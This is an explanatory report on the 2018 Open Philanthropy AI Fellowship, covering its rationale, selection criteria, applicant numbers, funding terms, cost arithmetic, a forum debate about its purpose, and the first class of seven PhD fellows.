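# The 2018 Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship: design, selection and funding terms

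## What was the fellowship, and what was it meant to achieve?

The Open Phil AI Fellowship was a programme that funded PhD study in artificial intelligence and machine learning. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy opened applications in 2017 and named five annual classes of fellows between 2018 and 2022. For the first class, it chose seven current or incoming PhD students from more than 180 applicants. The public write-up of the grant, *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class*, gives the award date as May 2018 and the cost as roughly $1.2 million over five years. The seven fellows studied at Stanford, Oxford, ETH Zurich, MIT, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon, and their subjects ranged from poker-playing programs to robots that can learn without doing damage.

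Open Philanthropy believed that AI might eventually change civilisation as much as farming or industry had. It thought the change would probably be for the better but saw serious risks, and it wanted able young researchers to devote their careers to making a good outcome more likely.

### The funder and its case for AI

In 2018 the organisation was called the Open Philanthropy Project, and it took the name Coefficient Giving in 2025. Karnofsky reported in *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* that it had finished separating from the charity evaluator GiveWell during 2017 and had recommended well over $100 million in grants that year.

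Open Philanthropy usually writes that it "recommended" a grant. Its staff look for opportunities, investigate them and advise funding them, but the payer is often Good Ventures, a foundation that Open Philanthropy describes as its partner organisation. The fellowship therefore appears in both organisations' records. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* lists the award among the foundation's own grants, with the same date and a slightly lower total, and gives its purpose as scholarship support for seven researchers.

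In 2016, Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky explained why AI should be a major priority alongside the organisation's other causes, which included farm animal welfare and criminal justice reform. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he applied the three tests Open Philanthropy used for any cause: how much is at stake, how little others are doing about it, and whether useful work is possible.

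He based his view of the stakes on transformative AI, meaning AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He was moderately confident that the chance of its arriving within 20 years was at least 10 per cent, and highly confident that it was at least 1 per cent. He worried most that someone might misuse such a powerful technology, or that a capable system might pursue a badly specified goal in ways its designers did not intend. He did not think a catastrophic accident was likely overall, since he expected people to take precautions, but he argued from expected value that a modest probability of an enormous loss can outweigh a more likely but smaller one.

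The second test is the most relevant to the fellowship. Karnofsky saw that AI research was a large and growing field, but that little of it aimed to reduce these risks. He also saw that the few small organisations working to reduce them had few people with experience in mainstream machine learning. Academic culture gave researchers little incentive to move between the two groups. He wanted leading machine learning researchers to take leading roles in thinking about the risks.

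Karnofsky had long thought the third test the hardest to pass, because transformative AI might be more than a century away and work done on it now could easily be futile. But he pointed to technical problems that researchers could already study, such as how to stop a learning system from tampering with its reward signal. He also argued that having more people with strong technical backgrounds would be valuable later even if their early work came to nothing. That argument is difficult to test, because almost any spending on people could be justified by a distant benefit. Karnofsky himself said the approach would work best if the people were doing good and plausibly useful work in the meantime. The grants he expected to make included "pipeline building", meaning programmes, "such as fellowships", that would produce more people versed in both the technology and its risks.

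By 2017 AI had become one of the organisation's largest commitments. Karnofsky's review of that year puts its giving on AI risks at about $40 million, twice what went to either farm animal welfare or criminal justice reform. OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, received $30 million of it. Another $6.5 million went to technical safety research through three grants to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Berkeley AI Research and Percy Liang's lab at Stanford. MIRI's share was $3.75 million over three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*.

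The fellowship was small compared with these. Spread evenly over five years, the first class cost about $250,000 a year, or roughly 0.6 per cent of the AI total for 2017. When Karnofsky listed the highlights of 2018 in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, he mentioned a new policy centre at Georgetown University as the largest AI grant and did not include the fellowship.

### Daniel Dewey and the plan to build a field

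Daniel Dewey, as grant investigator, was responsible for examining and recommending the grant for the 2018 class. He had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute, two organisations concerned with catastrophic risks, and had been a research associate at MIRI. In 2015 he helped the Future of Life Institute run a grant competition for research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". The institute chose 37 research teams to share about $7 million from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy, according to its *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Dewey then joined Open Philanthropy as its programme officer for AI risks.

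The competition left Open Philanthropy with some doubts about funding research this way. Its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) describes a growing concern that researchers might propose projects that were about safety in name only, and use the money to continue work they would have done anyway. The competition had also funded multi-year projects through successive one-year grants, and Open Philanthropy concluded that awarding multi-year grants from the start would make it easier for recipients to plan and hire.

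In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a talk given a few months before the first fellowship awards, Dewey (2017) said he wanted to work next on field-building, which meant spending to raise the number and quality of people working on a problem rather than paying for a single piece of research. He asked his audience to compare a world where transformative AI arrives when hardly anyone has made a career of thinking about its long-term effects with one where such people have been around for years and have had time to criticise each other's work. He thought good outcomes were much more likely in the second.

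Dewey also had a practical reason for focusing on field growth. Funders can't test which grants improve the long-term future, but they can observe a field's growth and study which kinds of support speed it up. Growth is only a proxy, since a field could expand without making AI any safer. Dewey acknowledged that field growth might not be the right strategy.

Dewey said that a research field has a chicken-and-egg problem because it needs professors who can host students, students who want to work on the problems, and workshops where they can meet. Open Philanthropy had begun with the professors, and most of its support for students had reached them through their supervisors' grants. Dewey now hoped to offer a PhD fellowship "this fall", a common way of supporting machine learning students but a new one for his organisation. He expected many of the best ideas to come from students who met these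 questions early and had time to try a range of approaches. He also argued that turning doctoral students' attention to the problem is among the quickest ways to get experts, because they already have many of the necessary skills. This was his answer to the worry that a PhD takes too long if powerful AI is close. He left the details of the fellowship open, calling it "sort of experimental and iterative".

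Two smaller awards from 2018 fit this plan. Open Philanthropy recommended about $159,000 in scholarships for two AI researchers, again with Dewey as investigator, and described the money as part of an effort to grow the field of technical AI safety.

### The stated aims and the broad mandate

Open Philanthropy stated two aims for the fellowship. It wanted to fund a few talented students, and it wanted them to form a community that had "a culture of trust, debate, excitement, and intellectual excellence". To build that community, it planned gatherings once or twice a year where fellows could get to know one another, learn about each other's work and meet other researchers who shared their interests. Neither aim included a specific result, such as a safer training method or a set number of papers.

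Open Philanthropy was similarly restrained in what it asked of the fellows, giving them a "broad mandate". They were to work out for themselves which research would matter most, exchange ideas and build a community with like-minded students and professors, and then do whatever they thought most likely to make progress in AI turn out well.

With a project grant, reviewers make that judgement. In the Future of Life Institute's competition, for example, a panel of experts compared researchers' proposals, and the winning ones were funded. Open Philanthropy's fellows had no such project to deliver. The clearest description of their freedom is in the last version of the programme's own page, Open Philanthropy's *AI Fellowship*, which dates from after the 2018 awards. Under those later terms, an applicant's research interests were not binding, and fellows could change topic within AI and machine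 learning as they saw fit. A student who came in to study why image classifiers fail on doctored pictures could switch a year later to a problem they thought mattered more. No public document states whether the first class had exactly these terms, though the 2018 mandate suggests a similar freedom.

Despite this freedom, Open Philanthropy had views on what to research. In his talk, Dewey named two priorities. The first was reward learning, which means getting a system to work out what people want when nobody can write the goal down as a simple measure, and the second was reliability, which means making sure that a system trained in a narrow range of situations does not behave quite differently in new ones. When MIRI publicised the first call for applications, it pointed readers to Open Philanthropy's partial list of key topics in AI alignment, the problem of building systems that reliably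 try to do what their designers intend. The later programme page has a similar list, with interpretability (the study of how trained models work inside) as a third heading. Open Philanthropy described the topics on that page as examples and encouraged applications on others.

A broad mandate suits a funder that is unsure which research will matter. It may also lead to fewer projects that are about safety in name only, since students who don't have to promise a project have less reason to present other work as safety research. That is an inference, because Open Philanthropy never publicly linked the fellowship's design to the lessons of the competition. But a funder that has promised freedom can do little if a fellow moves into ordinary machine learning. The fellowship therefore depends heavily on choosing people who already care about the long-term effects of AI, which was one of Open Philanthropy's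 selection criteria.

The fellowship's design is in some tension with how Dewey dealt with professors. He described those grants as personal and hands-on, because the problems that interested his organisation were unusual and hard to explain, and he thought it important to talk them through at length. An open competition followed by a free choice of topic allows much less of that. The planned gatherings look like a partial substitute, since fellows could learn about the funder's concerns in conversation without taking instructions, although Open Philanthropy described them only as a way to build a community.

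Open Philanthropy described the fellowship's goal more narrowly over time. In 2018, fellows were to improve outcomes from progress in AI, which could cover almost any benefit. By the last version of the programme page, Open Philanthropy was looking for students whose research would make it less likely that advanced AI systems pose a global catastrophic risk. The description kept the words "broad mandate", which also appear in the call for applications reprinted in UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020).

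### From the first call to the pause

The earliest dated record of the programme is a newsletter of 24 September 2017, in which MIRI (2017) announced that Open Philanthropy was accepting applicants to an "AI Fellows Program". The 10 October issue of the *EA Newsletter* (2017), which is sent to followers of the effective altruism movement, gave the deadline as 3 November. The awards were made six months later under the name Open Phil AI Fellowship. Later rounds for which dates survive followed a similar calendar, with a call for applications in the autumn and a new class of fellows in the spring.

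Open Philanthropy lists five classes in its grants database:

| Class | Fellows | Total recommended |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | $1,245,000 |
| 2019 | 8 | $2,325,000 |
| 2020 | 10 | $2,300,000 |
| 2021 | 4 | $1,000,000 |
| 2022 | 11 | $1,840,000 |

That makes 40 fellows and about $8.7 million. The count is slightly uncertain because Good Ventures lists five fellows and $1.3 million for the 2021 class, and neither organisation explains the difference.

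According to Open Philanthropy, Dewey was the sole investigator for the first two classes and shared the role with Catherine Olsson for the third. Their colleague Asya Bergal issued the last call for applications that can be dated, *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (Bergal, 2021), on 15 October 2021 through a mailing list for women in machine learning. The resulting class, named in April 2022, was the largest of the five and the last. Some of its members also held fellowships from the Future of Life Institute, and the two organizations split the cost of those students equally.

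Open Philanthropy later added an undated notice to the programme page saying that it would take no new applications that year and that the fellowship was "on pause until further notice". By then students could apply for other funding, including the Future of Life Institute's fellowships and a separate Open Philanthropy programme for people early in their careers. That programme could also pay for graduate study, and Open Philanthropy automatically considered all fellowship applicants for it. These alternatives may have made a dedicated PhD programme seem less necessary, but the notice gives no reason for the pause, and a search found no public explanation elsewhere.

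## Who could apply, and how were the fellows chosen?

The fellowship was open to current and incoming PhD students in artificial intelligence or machine learning, in any country. Most of the detail comes from later rounds. Open Philanthropy made its first call in autumn 2017, and a search found newsletters announcing the call but no copy of it. The best guide to that year's rules is therefore the group of people Open Philanthropy chose.

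### Eligibility

The October 2020 call, carried by UCSB GradPost, limited the award to full-time PhD students but did not restrict their country or their research topic within AI. A year later, Bergal specified that incoming students could apply as well as current ones, and she welcomed students who already had funding if the programme's mission and community appealed to them. By then, at least, applicants did not have to show financial need.

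One older source for the rules is a directory entry from GradFund, a Rutgers University office that helps graduate students find funding. The entry covers the round that closed on 25 October 2019, and its tags mark the award as open to both American and international students. The tags are weak evidence, because they also mark the award as suitable for MBA and medical students, while the entry's summary describes a programme for PhD students.

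The biographies that Open Philanthropy published with the grant are better evidence for 2018. One fellow had not yet begun his PhD at Berkeley and was due to finish his bachelor's degree in June, the month after the award. Applications were due in early November, well before American universities usually decide on doctoral admissions, so Open Philanthropy was presumably willing to consider people who did not yet have a PhD place. Three of the seven fellows were studying in Europe. Not all were in computer science departments; one was in brain and cognitive sciences and another in engineering science.

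According to the biographies, one of the Oxford students was also a research scientist at DeepMind, the London AI laboratory. Either Open Philanthropy introduced the full-time rule later, or it did not object to students holding a job alongside their degree.

### The four criteria

Open Philanthropy said it chose the first class for their academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning, and interest in building their research around the large-scale, long-run effects of AI. The same four reasons appear in the University of Oxford's notice about one of its students, *DPhil student Ruth Fong selected as AI Fellow*, and in the announcement of every later class, through the Good Ventures entry for 2022. Open Philanthropy never published definitions of these criteria or explained how it weighed them against one another. The evidence an applicant could have offered can only be inferred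 from the fellows' biographies and from what applications for doctoral funding usually contain.

Academic excellence is the easiest to document. Grades, prizes, publications and a professor's opinion of how a student compares with others all count towards it. Two of the 2018 fellows had won best paper awards at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference that has since been renamed, and one had been a Rhodes Scholar. Applicants still finishing a first degree would usually have had fewer publications, so their coursework and referees probably mattered more.

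Technical knowledge overlaps with research ability, but good marks don't guarantee it. Papers, working software and time in a research group are stronger evidence, and a former supervisor can say which parts of a joint project the student did. Some of the first class had unusually strong evidence of this kind. One fellow had created the first program to defeat top players at no-limit poker, and another was a founding member of the team behind the Go-playing program AlphaGo.

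Careful reasoning is much harder to see in a list of achievements. An essay on an open question could show it, as could an interview in which someone challenges the applicant's argument. Open Philanthropy had good reason to look for it because the mandate was broad, and fellows who chose badly were unlikely to find out soon. But the version of the 2020 call that GradPost carried names only academic excellence, technical knowledge and an interest in making good outcomes from transformative AI more likely. Careful reasoning was listed again when Open Philanthropy announced the 2021 class. GradPost's notice may simply have been shortened, but a student who relied on it would not have known to demonstrate careful reasoning.

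The wording of the remaining criterion, interest in AI's long-term impacts, also varied. In its 2018 announcement, Open Philanthropy referred to making those impacts "a central focus" of research. In its 2020 call, it asked for an interest in good outcomes, which a student could have while working on something unrelated. In 2021, Bergal wrote "a focus of their work", without "central". Open Philanthropy may have intended no difference, but read literally, the 2018 wording is the strictest. It would exclude a student who worried about AI's long-term impacts but planned to spend the PhD improving machine translation.

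Applicants could support a claim of interest with a personal statement, earlier work on reliability, or an account of how their thinking had developed. The statement is the weakest evidence, because anyone who wants several years of funding has a reason to express the interest the funder is looking for. Open Philanthropy already knew about this problem from the Future of Life Institute's grant competition.

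The 2018 biographies give little evidence of how strictly Open Philanthropy applied the test. Three of the seven describe research on making systems reliable, letting robots learn safely, or understanding what happens inside neural networks. None mentions the long-term effects of AI, but these are short public profiles, and the applications may have contained much more on the subject.

### From application to award

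Open Philanthropy disclosed very little about the selection process. In 2021, applications closed on 29 October and letters of recommendation were due a week later. The first round probably used letters too, since they are standard in doctoral funding, but no public document confirms this.

There is no public copy of the 2018 application form, and Open Philanthropy did not say whether it asked for an essay or a research proposal. It also published nothing about interviews, a shortlist, scoring or outside reviewers. The only person it named in connection with the 2018 decision was Daniel Dewey, the grant investigator, and his title doesn't show whether he read every application or had help.

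The team was small. According to *New roles on my team*, a later recruitment post, Dewey led the technical AI programme at first and Catherine Olsson had joined him by around 2019. Olsson had experience in the applicants' field. *Catherine Olsson ’08* (Collins, 2020), a profile in her old school's magazine, lists earlier jobs at Google Brain and OpenAI. One person could have managed the first round, since 180 applications at half an hour each take 90 hours, or a little over two working weeks. However, half an hour may not be enough to judge someone's reasoning.

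Open Philanthropy also tried to widen the pool. Bergal's 2021 call went to a mailing list for women in the field and especially encouraged women and members of minorities to apply. There are earlier signs of the same concern. In early 2020 a contributor to the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, counted people of colour on the staff of organisations concerned with the long-term future. Relying mostly on photographs, the contributor counted nine among the fellowship's first 15 members. This was by far the highest share of any organisation examined, though about what one would expect from leading American computer science departments.

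The contributor suggested that others could learn from how the programme found and selected candidates. Olsson replied that she and Dewey ran the programme and would be delighted to talk to anyone who was hiring or running a fellowship (*All of catherio's Comments + Replies*, the forum's record of her posts). She did not describe their methods in public.

### How selective was it?

Open Philanthropy published the number of applicants for four of the five classes, including more than 175 for 2019 and more than 380 for 2020. The figures for the first three years are minimums, so the shares calculated from them are upper limits.

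| Class | Applicants | Fellows | Share chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | more than 180 | 7 | at most 3.9% |
| 2019 | more than 175 | 8 | at most 4.6% |
| 2020 | more than 380 | 10 | at most 2.6% |
| 2021 | 397 | 4 | 1.0% |
| 2022 | not published | 11 | unknown |

If the 2021 class had five members, as Good Ventures lists it, the share for that year rises to about 1.3 per cent. Over the four years with figures, Open Philanthropy chose 29 fellows from more than 1,130 applications, or about one in 39. Some students may have applied more than once, so there could have been fewer applicants than applications.

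Applications more than doubled between 2019 and 2020, but the class of fellows grew only from eight to ten. In 2021 applications rose slightly again, but the class shrank to four. Open Philanthropy did not explain these changes. It may have held to a fixed standard and left places empty, its budget may have changed, or some chosen candidates may have turned it down.

Company fellowships were similarly competitive. Meta Research's *Announcing the 2018 Facebook Fellows and Emerging Scholars* (2018) reports that Facebook chose 17 fellows from over 800 applications, at most 2.1 per cent, or 2.9 per cent counting the six "Emerging Scholars" it also named. On these figures Facebook's programme was somewhat harder to get into than the first Open Phil class, but the applicant pools differed. Facebook's programme was in its seventh year and covered all of computer science and engineering, while Open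 Philanthropy's was new, restricted to AI, and likely to put off students with no interest in AI's long-term effects. A student's chances depended on who else applied, and neither organisation published anything about the strength of the candidates it rejected.

### Strong students or committed ones?

Open Philanthropy looked for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in the long-term impacts of AI. Only the last criterion concerned what students cared about rather than their ability, and it did not require any record of work on AI safety. Open Philanthropy had decided to look for outstanding machine learning students who might take up the problem, rather than people already committed to it.

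Open Philanthropy also funded two separate scholarships in 2018, which it said were to support "value-aligned and qualified early-career researchers". In effective altruism, "value-aligned" usually means sharing the movement's aims. That wording puts commitment before ability, whereas the fellowship's list of criteria begins with academic excellence. Open Philanthropy classed the scholarships as discretionary support, did not name the recipients, and mentioned no competition. Dewey investigated both the fellowship and the scholarship grants, so the difference probably doesn't come from two officers having different preferences.

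Open Philanthropy's 2020 call was open to students interested in any topic in AI. The Future of Life Institute's later Vitalik Buterin PhD fellowship, described in *PhD Fellows*, is only for students who plan to research AI existential safety, the prevention of catastrophes that could end or permanently cripple humanity. Existing PhD students qualify if they would otherwise lack the funding to do that research.

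Outsiders found Open Philanthropy's choice puzzling, and the fullest public discussion of it was on the EA Forum. On 19 November 2019, after Open Philanthropy had named two classes, a user called anon-a published *AI safety scholarships look worth-funding (if other funding is sane)*. Anon-a pointed out that funders already supported particular groups of young safety researchers, including the Open Phil fellows. PhD students around the world who cared about safety included all these groups and were not much weaker on average, anon-a reasoned, so if the smaller groups deserved support, the wider pool did too. Anon-a also argued that students who brought their own money could better negotiate for a good supervisor and the freedom to choose their research.

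The proposal was for no more than three scholarships a year, and anon-a tried to answer the likely objections. One was adverse selection, because students who still need money may be the ones whom universities and other funders have passed over. To deal with that, anon-a suggested making each scholarship conditional on a place at a top-ten university. Another was the burden on assessors, but anon-a argued that reading roughly 100 applications would take little time compared with the research that three extra students could do in five years.

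Another user doubted that the scholarships would give students much freedom, since good candidates rarely go unfunded and students depend on their supervisors' interest anyway. The same user thought that the existing schemes had other purposes, and that Open Philanthropy might mostly be trying to raise the prestige of AI safety. On this view, the fellowship funded people who were already highly regarded so that their reputation would improve the standing of a subject that many researchers did not yet take seriously.

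Olsson replied that the post had misdescribed the programme, and that the fellows were "mostly not early-career 'AI safety' researchers". There were 15 fellows by then. Olsson had not been an investigator for either class, but she was working on the programme, and her description fits the 2018 biographies. She also objected to judging the larger pool by the strength of the smaller groups within it. A large set can contain a strong group without being nearly as strong on average, so anyone who believes that a particular set is that strong needs separate evidence. Her objection is sound. If Open Philanthropy picked well, the seven fellows it chose in 2018 would have been a good deal stronger than the other 170 or more applicants.

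In response, anon-a dropped the Open Phil fellows from the argument, reasoning that a programme that did not expect safety research from its fellows must have quite a different justification. Anon-a still thought the remaining groups were comparable to safety-minded PhD students at universities ranked between tenth and thirtieth. Olsson had said at the start that she would not give Open Philanthropy's full case for the fellowship, and her reply did not address the suggestion about prestige.

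Prestige is plausibly part of that case. Karnofsky had hoped to attract leading machine learning researchers, which would be hard to do in a field that few respected academics had joined. But a funder that wanted only prestige would have little reason to care what its fellows studied afterwards, and no need to ask about their interest in the long term. The criteria and the planned gatherings suggest that Open Philanthropy hoped to recruit at least some of the fellows.

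Olsson came closest to defending this approach in a separate exchange on the forum. She asked her correspondent to think of the fellowship as a community, "not just individual scholarships handed out", and as a project that would take several years to build. If that is right, a student's interests at selection matter less than how several years in that community might change them, and it makes sense to choose for ability and openness. Her correspondent was not fully persuaded, replying that a community's value could still depend on how relevant its members' research interests were, but was interested to see the results over the coming years.

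## What did a fellow receive, and for how long?

In the rounds whose terms are still available, Open Philanthropy paid each fellow's tuition and fees, a stipend of $40,000 a year for living costs, and $10,000 a year in research support. This support normally lasted from the year of selection until the end of the fifth year of the PhD. No public document gives the amounts for 2018, so we can only infer that the first class received the same.

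### The yearly package

GradFund published the earliest statement of the terms in its entry for the round that closed in October 2019, about a year and a half after the first awards. UCSB GradPost in 2020 and Bergal in 2021 gave the same amounts, so the stipend did not change over three rounds. Bergal added that the research support was for travel, equipment and other research expenses, so a fellow could presumably go to a conference or buy a computer without asking a supervisor for the money.

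Under the 2019 and 2020 terms, funding ended after the fifth year of the PhD. A student chosen just before starting a PhD would get five years of support, while one chosen in the spring of the second year would get three, if payments began that autumn. In 2021, Bergal offered up to five years of support "with the possibility of renewal for subsequent years", and did not mention the fifth-year limit. Renewal could matter a good deal in the United States, where many students take longer than five years to finish. Open Philanthropy did not publish the conditions for renewal or the number of fellows who received it.

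On the 2018 grant page, Open Philanthropy called its total for the first class an estimate because it was unsure about future tuition costs and currency exchange rates. The awards must therefore have covered at least some tuition, for more than one year, and some of the costs must have been in foreign currencies. The page does not mention a stipend or research support.

### Three totals for one class

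Open Philanthropy put the cost at about $1.1 million over five years when it announced the class, and the University of Oxford repeated that figure in its notice. Good Ventures lists $1,135,000, which is probably the same sum before rounding. The grant page on Open Philanthropy's site lists $1,245,000, which is $110,000, or almost 10 per cent, more than the Good Ventures figure.

The most likely explanation is that Open Philanthropy revised its estimate and Good Ventures kept the old one. Open Philanthropy warned when it published the grant for the following year's class that the number might change "as costs are finalized". The 2018 page doesn't include that warning, but it lists the same reasons for uncertainty. The $110,000 difference is also small enough to have come from a single student, since it is roughly the cost of two more years for one fellow at $50,000 a year before tuition.

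The two organisations' totals for 2021 may differ because one includes an extra fellow, but both list seven fellows for 2018. The calculations below use $1,245,000.

### How many years did the money buy?

Both organisations describe the 2018 money as support for seven researchers "over five years", but the total is far too small to have funded each fellow for five years under the later terms.

At $50,000 a year in stipend and research support, funding an incoming student for five years would cost $250,000 before tuition. Funding seven such students would cost $1.75 million, about half a million dollars more than the whole $1,245,000 grant. Even without tuition, the grant could cover at most 24.9 years of support, or under 3.6 years for each of the seven fellows. If tuition averaged $20,000 a year, it could cover about 17.8 years, or about two and a half years each.

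If the later terms applied, "over five years" describes the longest award, not every award. The fellows' biographies fit this reading. One fellow had not yet started a PhD and could have used all five years, while another was in her second year and would have had three left. Their awards would have cost a combined $400,000 before tuition, leaving $845,000 for the other five fellows, enough for at most 3.4 years each.

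Another possibility is that the first class had less generous terms. A smaller stipend would make the same money last longer, so the published total fits either a short award at the full rate or a longer one at a lower rate.

### The average cost per fellow

The average award varied widely from class to class. The table shows Open Philanthropy's total for each class divided by the number of fellows, and how many years that average would cover at $50,000 a year if tuition were free.

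| Class | Average per fellow | Years at $50,000, ignoring tuition |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $178,000 | 3.6 |
| 2019 | $291,000 | 5.8 |
| 2020 | $230,000 | 4.6 |
| 2021 | $250,000 | 5.0 |
| 2022 | $167,000 | 3.3 |

The 2022 average understates what those fellows received, because the Future of Life Institute paid half the cost of some fellowships. There is no public record of such cost-sharing in 2018. Open Philanthropy has not explained why the first class cost so much less per fellow than the second, but the obvious possible explanations are tuition and the students' stage of study.

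Tuition probably accounts for some of the gap. American private universities charge especially high fees, and three of the seven 2018 fellows were at European universities, compared with one of the eight in 2019.

The students' stage probably matters too, and we can check this roughly using the 2019 biographies. Of the four students whose stage is given there, one was about to start, one was in the first year and two were in the second. Under the later terms, these four would have had 15 years of support in total, an average of 3.75 each. If the other four had the same average, stipends and research support for the class came to $1.5 million. That leaves $825,000 for tuition, or about $27,500 per fellow-year, which is plausible for a group that studied mostly in the United States.

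The 2018 total was too small to support seven fellows for 3.75 years each, which would have cost about $1.31 million even if every university had charged nothing. Lower tuition in Europe therefore cannot explain the whole difference. The first class must also have had less time left on average, received smaller payments, or had some of their costs covered by someone else. Less time left seems the most likely, since several of the seven already had substantial research records, but the biographies do not give enough starting dates to confirm it.

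Open Philanthropy was less generous with the two separate scholarships it funded in 2018. It provided a total of about $159,000 over two years, intended to cover tuition, fees, living expenses and travel. If both students studied for the full two years, each received about $40,000 a year, as much as a fellow on the later terms received in stipend alone.

### How the terms compared with other fellowships

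Technology companies also funded PhD students in machine learning, usually for a shorter time. Facebook's call for applications with an October 2018 deadline, reproduced in AlphaGamma's *Facebook Fellowship Program 2018*, offered two years of tuition and fees, $37,000 a year, and up to $5,000 for conference travel. A search did not find these terms on Facebook's own site, but Northeastern University's *Facebook* listing gives the same amounts for the company's Emerging Scholar awards that autumn. Facebook's own figure for a later round, in Meta Research's *Announcing the recipients of the 2020 Facebook Fellowship awards* (2020), is $42,000 including conference travel, which equals the earlier $37,000 plus $5,000.

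Bloomberg, the financial data company, started a fellowship for the 2018–19 academic year. According to Columbia University's *Bloomberg Data Science Ph.D. Fellowship* (2018), it was for students in their third year or later, who could renew it for up to three years in total.

The Future of Life Institute's later Vitalik Buterin fellowship, described in the institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships*, is the closest match, offering almost the same package as Open Philanthropy's.

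| Fellowship | Yearly stipend | Research or travel money | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Phil AI Fellowship, 2019–2021 calls | $40,000 | $10,000 a year | up to 5 years; renewal possible from 2021 |
| Facebook, 2018 call | $37,000 | up to $5,000 | 2 years |
| Bloomberg, 2018–19 | $35,000 | $5,000 | up to 3 years with renewal |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 call | $40,000 in the US, UK and Canada | $10,000 fund | 5 years; extension possible |

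All four also pay tuition. Open Philanthropy paid only about $8,000 a year more than Facebook, so the main difference was duration. An incoming student would receive $250,000 from Open Philanthropy over five years, compared with at most $84,000 from Facebook over two. For a student with two years left, the difference would be about $16,000. Few new students could have counted on Facebook's award, because the company weighted publications so heavily that it favoured people further into their PhDs.

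A student with two years of funding has to think about the next source of money almost at once. A longer award makes it easier to try slow or uncertain projects, which suited a programme that wanted its fellows to decide for themselves what research mattered.

The funders also wanted different things in return. Facebook asked applicants to explain how their research applied to the company, and Bloomberg's award came with a 12-week internship there. The Future of Life Institute asks its fellows to pledge half their gross pay to charity if they take a job at certain AI companies within two years of finishing. The pledge covers companies that the institute judges to be racing to build AI at least as capable as people without pushing for strong binding regulation. The institute counts Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among them. None of the surviving calls for the Open Phil fellowship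 mentions a condition like this.

The institute is not taking applications for any of its fellowships in autumn 2026 while it reassesses the programme. Open Philanthropy's fellowship is also on pause, so neither organisation currently offers new students a dedicated five-year award.

### Would the fellows have had funding anyway?

A generous fellowship may not lead to more research. In American computer science departments, the university or a supervisor's grants usually pay a PhD student's tuition and living costs in exchange for teaching or research work. In the EA Forum debate about safety scholarships, one commenter argued that good candidates therefore rarely go without funding. If that is true, Open Philanthropy's fellowship mostly saved universities and professors money. They could have spent the savings on another student, who might have had no interest in the long-term effects of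 AI.

Some evidence suggests that the fellows could have attracted other money. In January 2018, four months before the first awards, Meta Research named two of the seven among 13 finalists for Facebook's fellowship, from a field of more than 800, but neither won. Some later fellows already held other awards. One in the 2019 class had a Microsoft fellowship, and Open Philanthropy described one in the 2020 class as studying at Oxford on a Rhodes Scholarship. This does not show what any of them would have received without Open Philanthropy, which has published nothing on the question.

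Bergal's 2021 invitation to students who already had funding suggests that the fellowship was meant to do more than pay for PhDs that would not otherwise happen. These students would have been drawn by the other fellows and the planned gatherings. Bergal did not say whether they would receive the full stipend in addition to their existing funding.

But Open Philanthropy could have built a community without spending $50,000 a year plus tuition on each member. It could have invited well-funded students to the same gatherings and paid only for their travel. The larger sum is easier to justify if it also attracted stronger applicants or changed what the fellows worked on.

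The second possibility depends on how much freedom the fellowship gives a student. A student whose salary comes from a professor's grant generally has to work on what the grant is for, and a fellowship removes that obligation. The commenter doubted that this made much difference while students still relied on a supervisor's interest, but was unsure and asked people with machine learning PhDs for their views. The commenter also thought that extra money might help by letting students live closer to work or pay someone else to do their chores.

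The user who had proposed the scholarships replied that funded students could choose supervisors who were already interested in safety. That is a reasonable answer for someone who has not yet started a PhD, but it is less useful to a student who already has a supervisor, since changing to another can mean losing months of work and a valuable relationship. Only one of the seven fellows in 2018 had yet to begin. The money could make the other six less dependent on a supervisor's grants, but it came too late to help them choose the supervisor.

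## Who were the first seven fellows, and what did they go on to do?

Three of the first seven fellows were studying subjects close to what Open Philanthropy considered AI safety in 2018. The other four were working on language, problem-solving, statistical methods and games. According to their latest public profiles, three now teach at universities, two work at OpenAI, one does research for the engineering company Bosch, and one is a postdoctoral scholar studying language and the brain. Only Aditi Raghunathan's profiles include the safety of the most advanced AI models as an aim.

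### The announcement

Open Philanthropy introduced the class in a post titled "Announcing the 2018 AI Fellows", which an index dates to 4 June 2018. That date is unconfirmed, but it fits the biographies, which describe one fellow's June 2018 graduation as upcoming.

The biographies covered each fellow's university, supervisors and interests, but Open Philanthropy gave reasons only for its choice of the class as a whole, not for any particular fellow. Noam Brown's biography, for example, mentioned that he had built a program that beat top poker players, but didn't include what he had told the selectors about the long-term effects of AI.

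The University of Oxford's notice about Ruth Fong is an example of how universities passed on the news. It repeated the four criteria and, almost word for word, the description of the broad mandate. It left out the comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions and the warning of "significant risks", both of which are on Open Philanthropy's grant page. It also didn't mention that Chris Maddison, another of the seven, was at Oxford. Its main addition was a statement from Fong about her work and her concerns.

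The table shows the seven fellows' positions in 2018. The information comes from the biographies, except Gauthier's and Maddison's starting dates, which come from Gauthier's website and Maddison's CV.

| Fellow | University | Supervisors | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aditi Raghunathan | Stanford | Percy Liang | second year |
| Felix Berkenkamp | ETH Zurich | Andreas Krause, Angela Schoellig | not stated |
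| Ruth Fong | Oxford | Andrea Vedaldi | not stated |
| Jon Gauthier | MIT | Roger Levy, Joshua Tenenbaum | started September 2017 |
| Michael Janner | Berkeley | none named | about to start |
| Chris Maddison | Oxford | Yee Whye Teh, Arnaud Doucet | started 2016 |
| Noam Brown | Carnegie Mellon | Tuomas Sandholm | not stated |

Maddison and Fong both finished their PhDs in 2020, so if their funding began in autumn 2018, it cannot have lasted much more than two years. This supports the idea that the first class was cheap partly because its members had less time left in their PhDs.

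### Robustness, safe learning and interpretability

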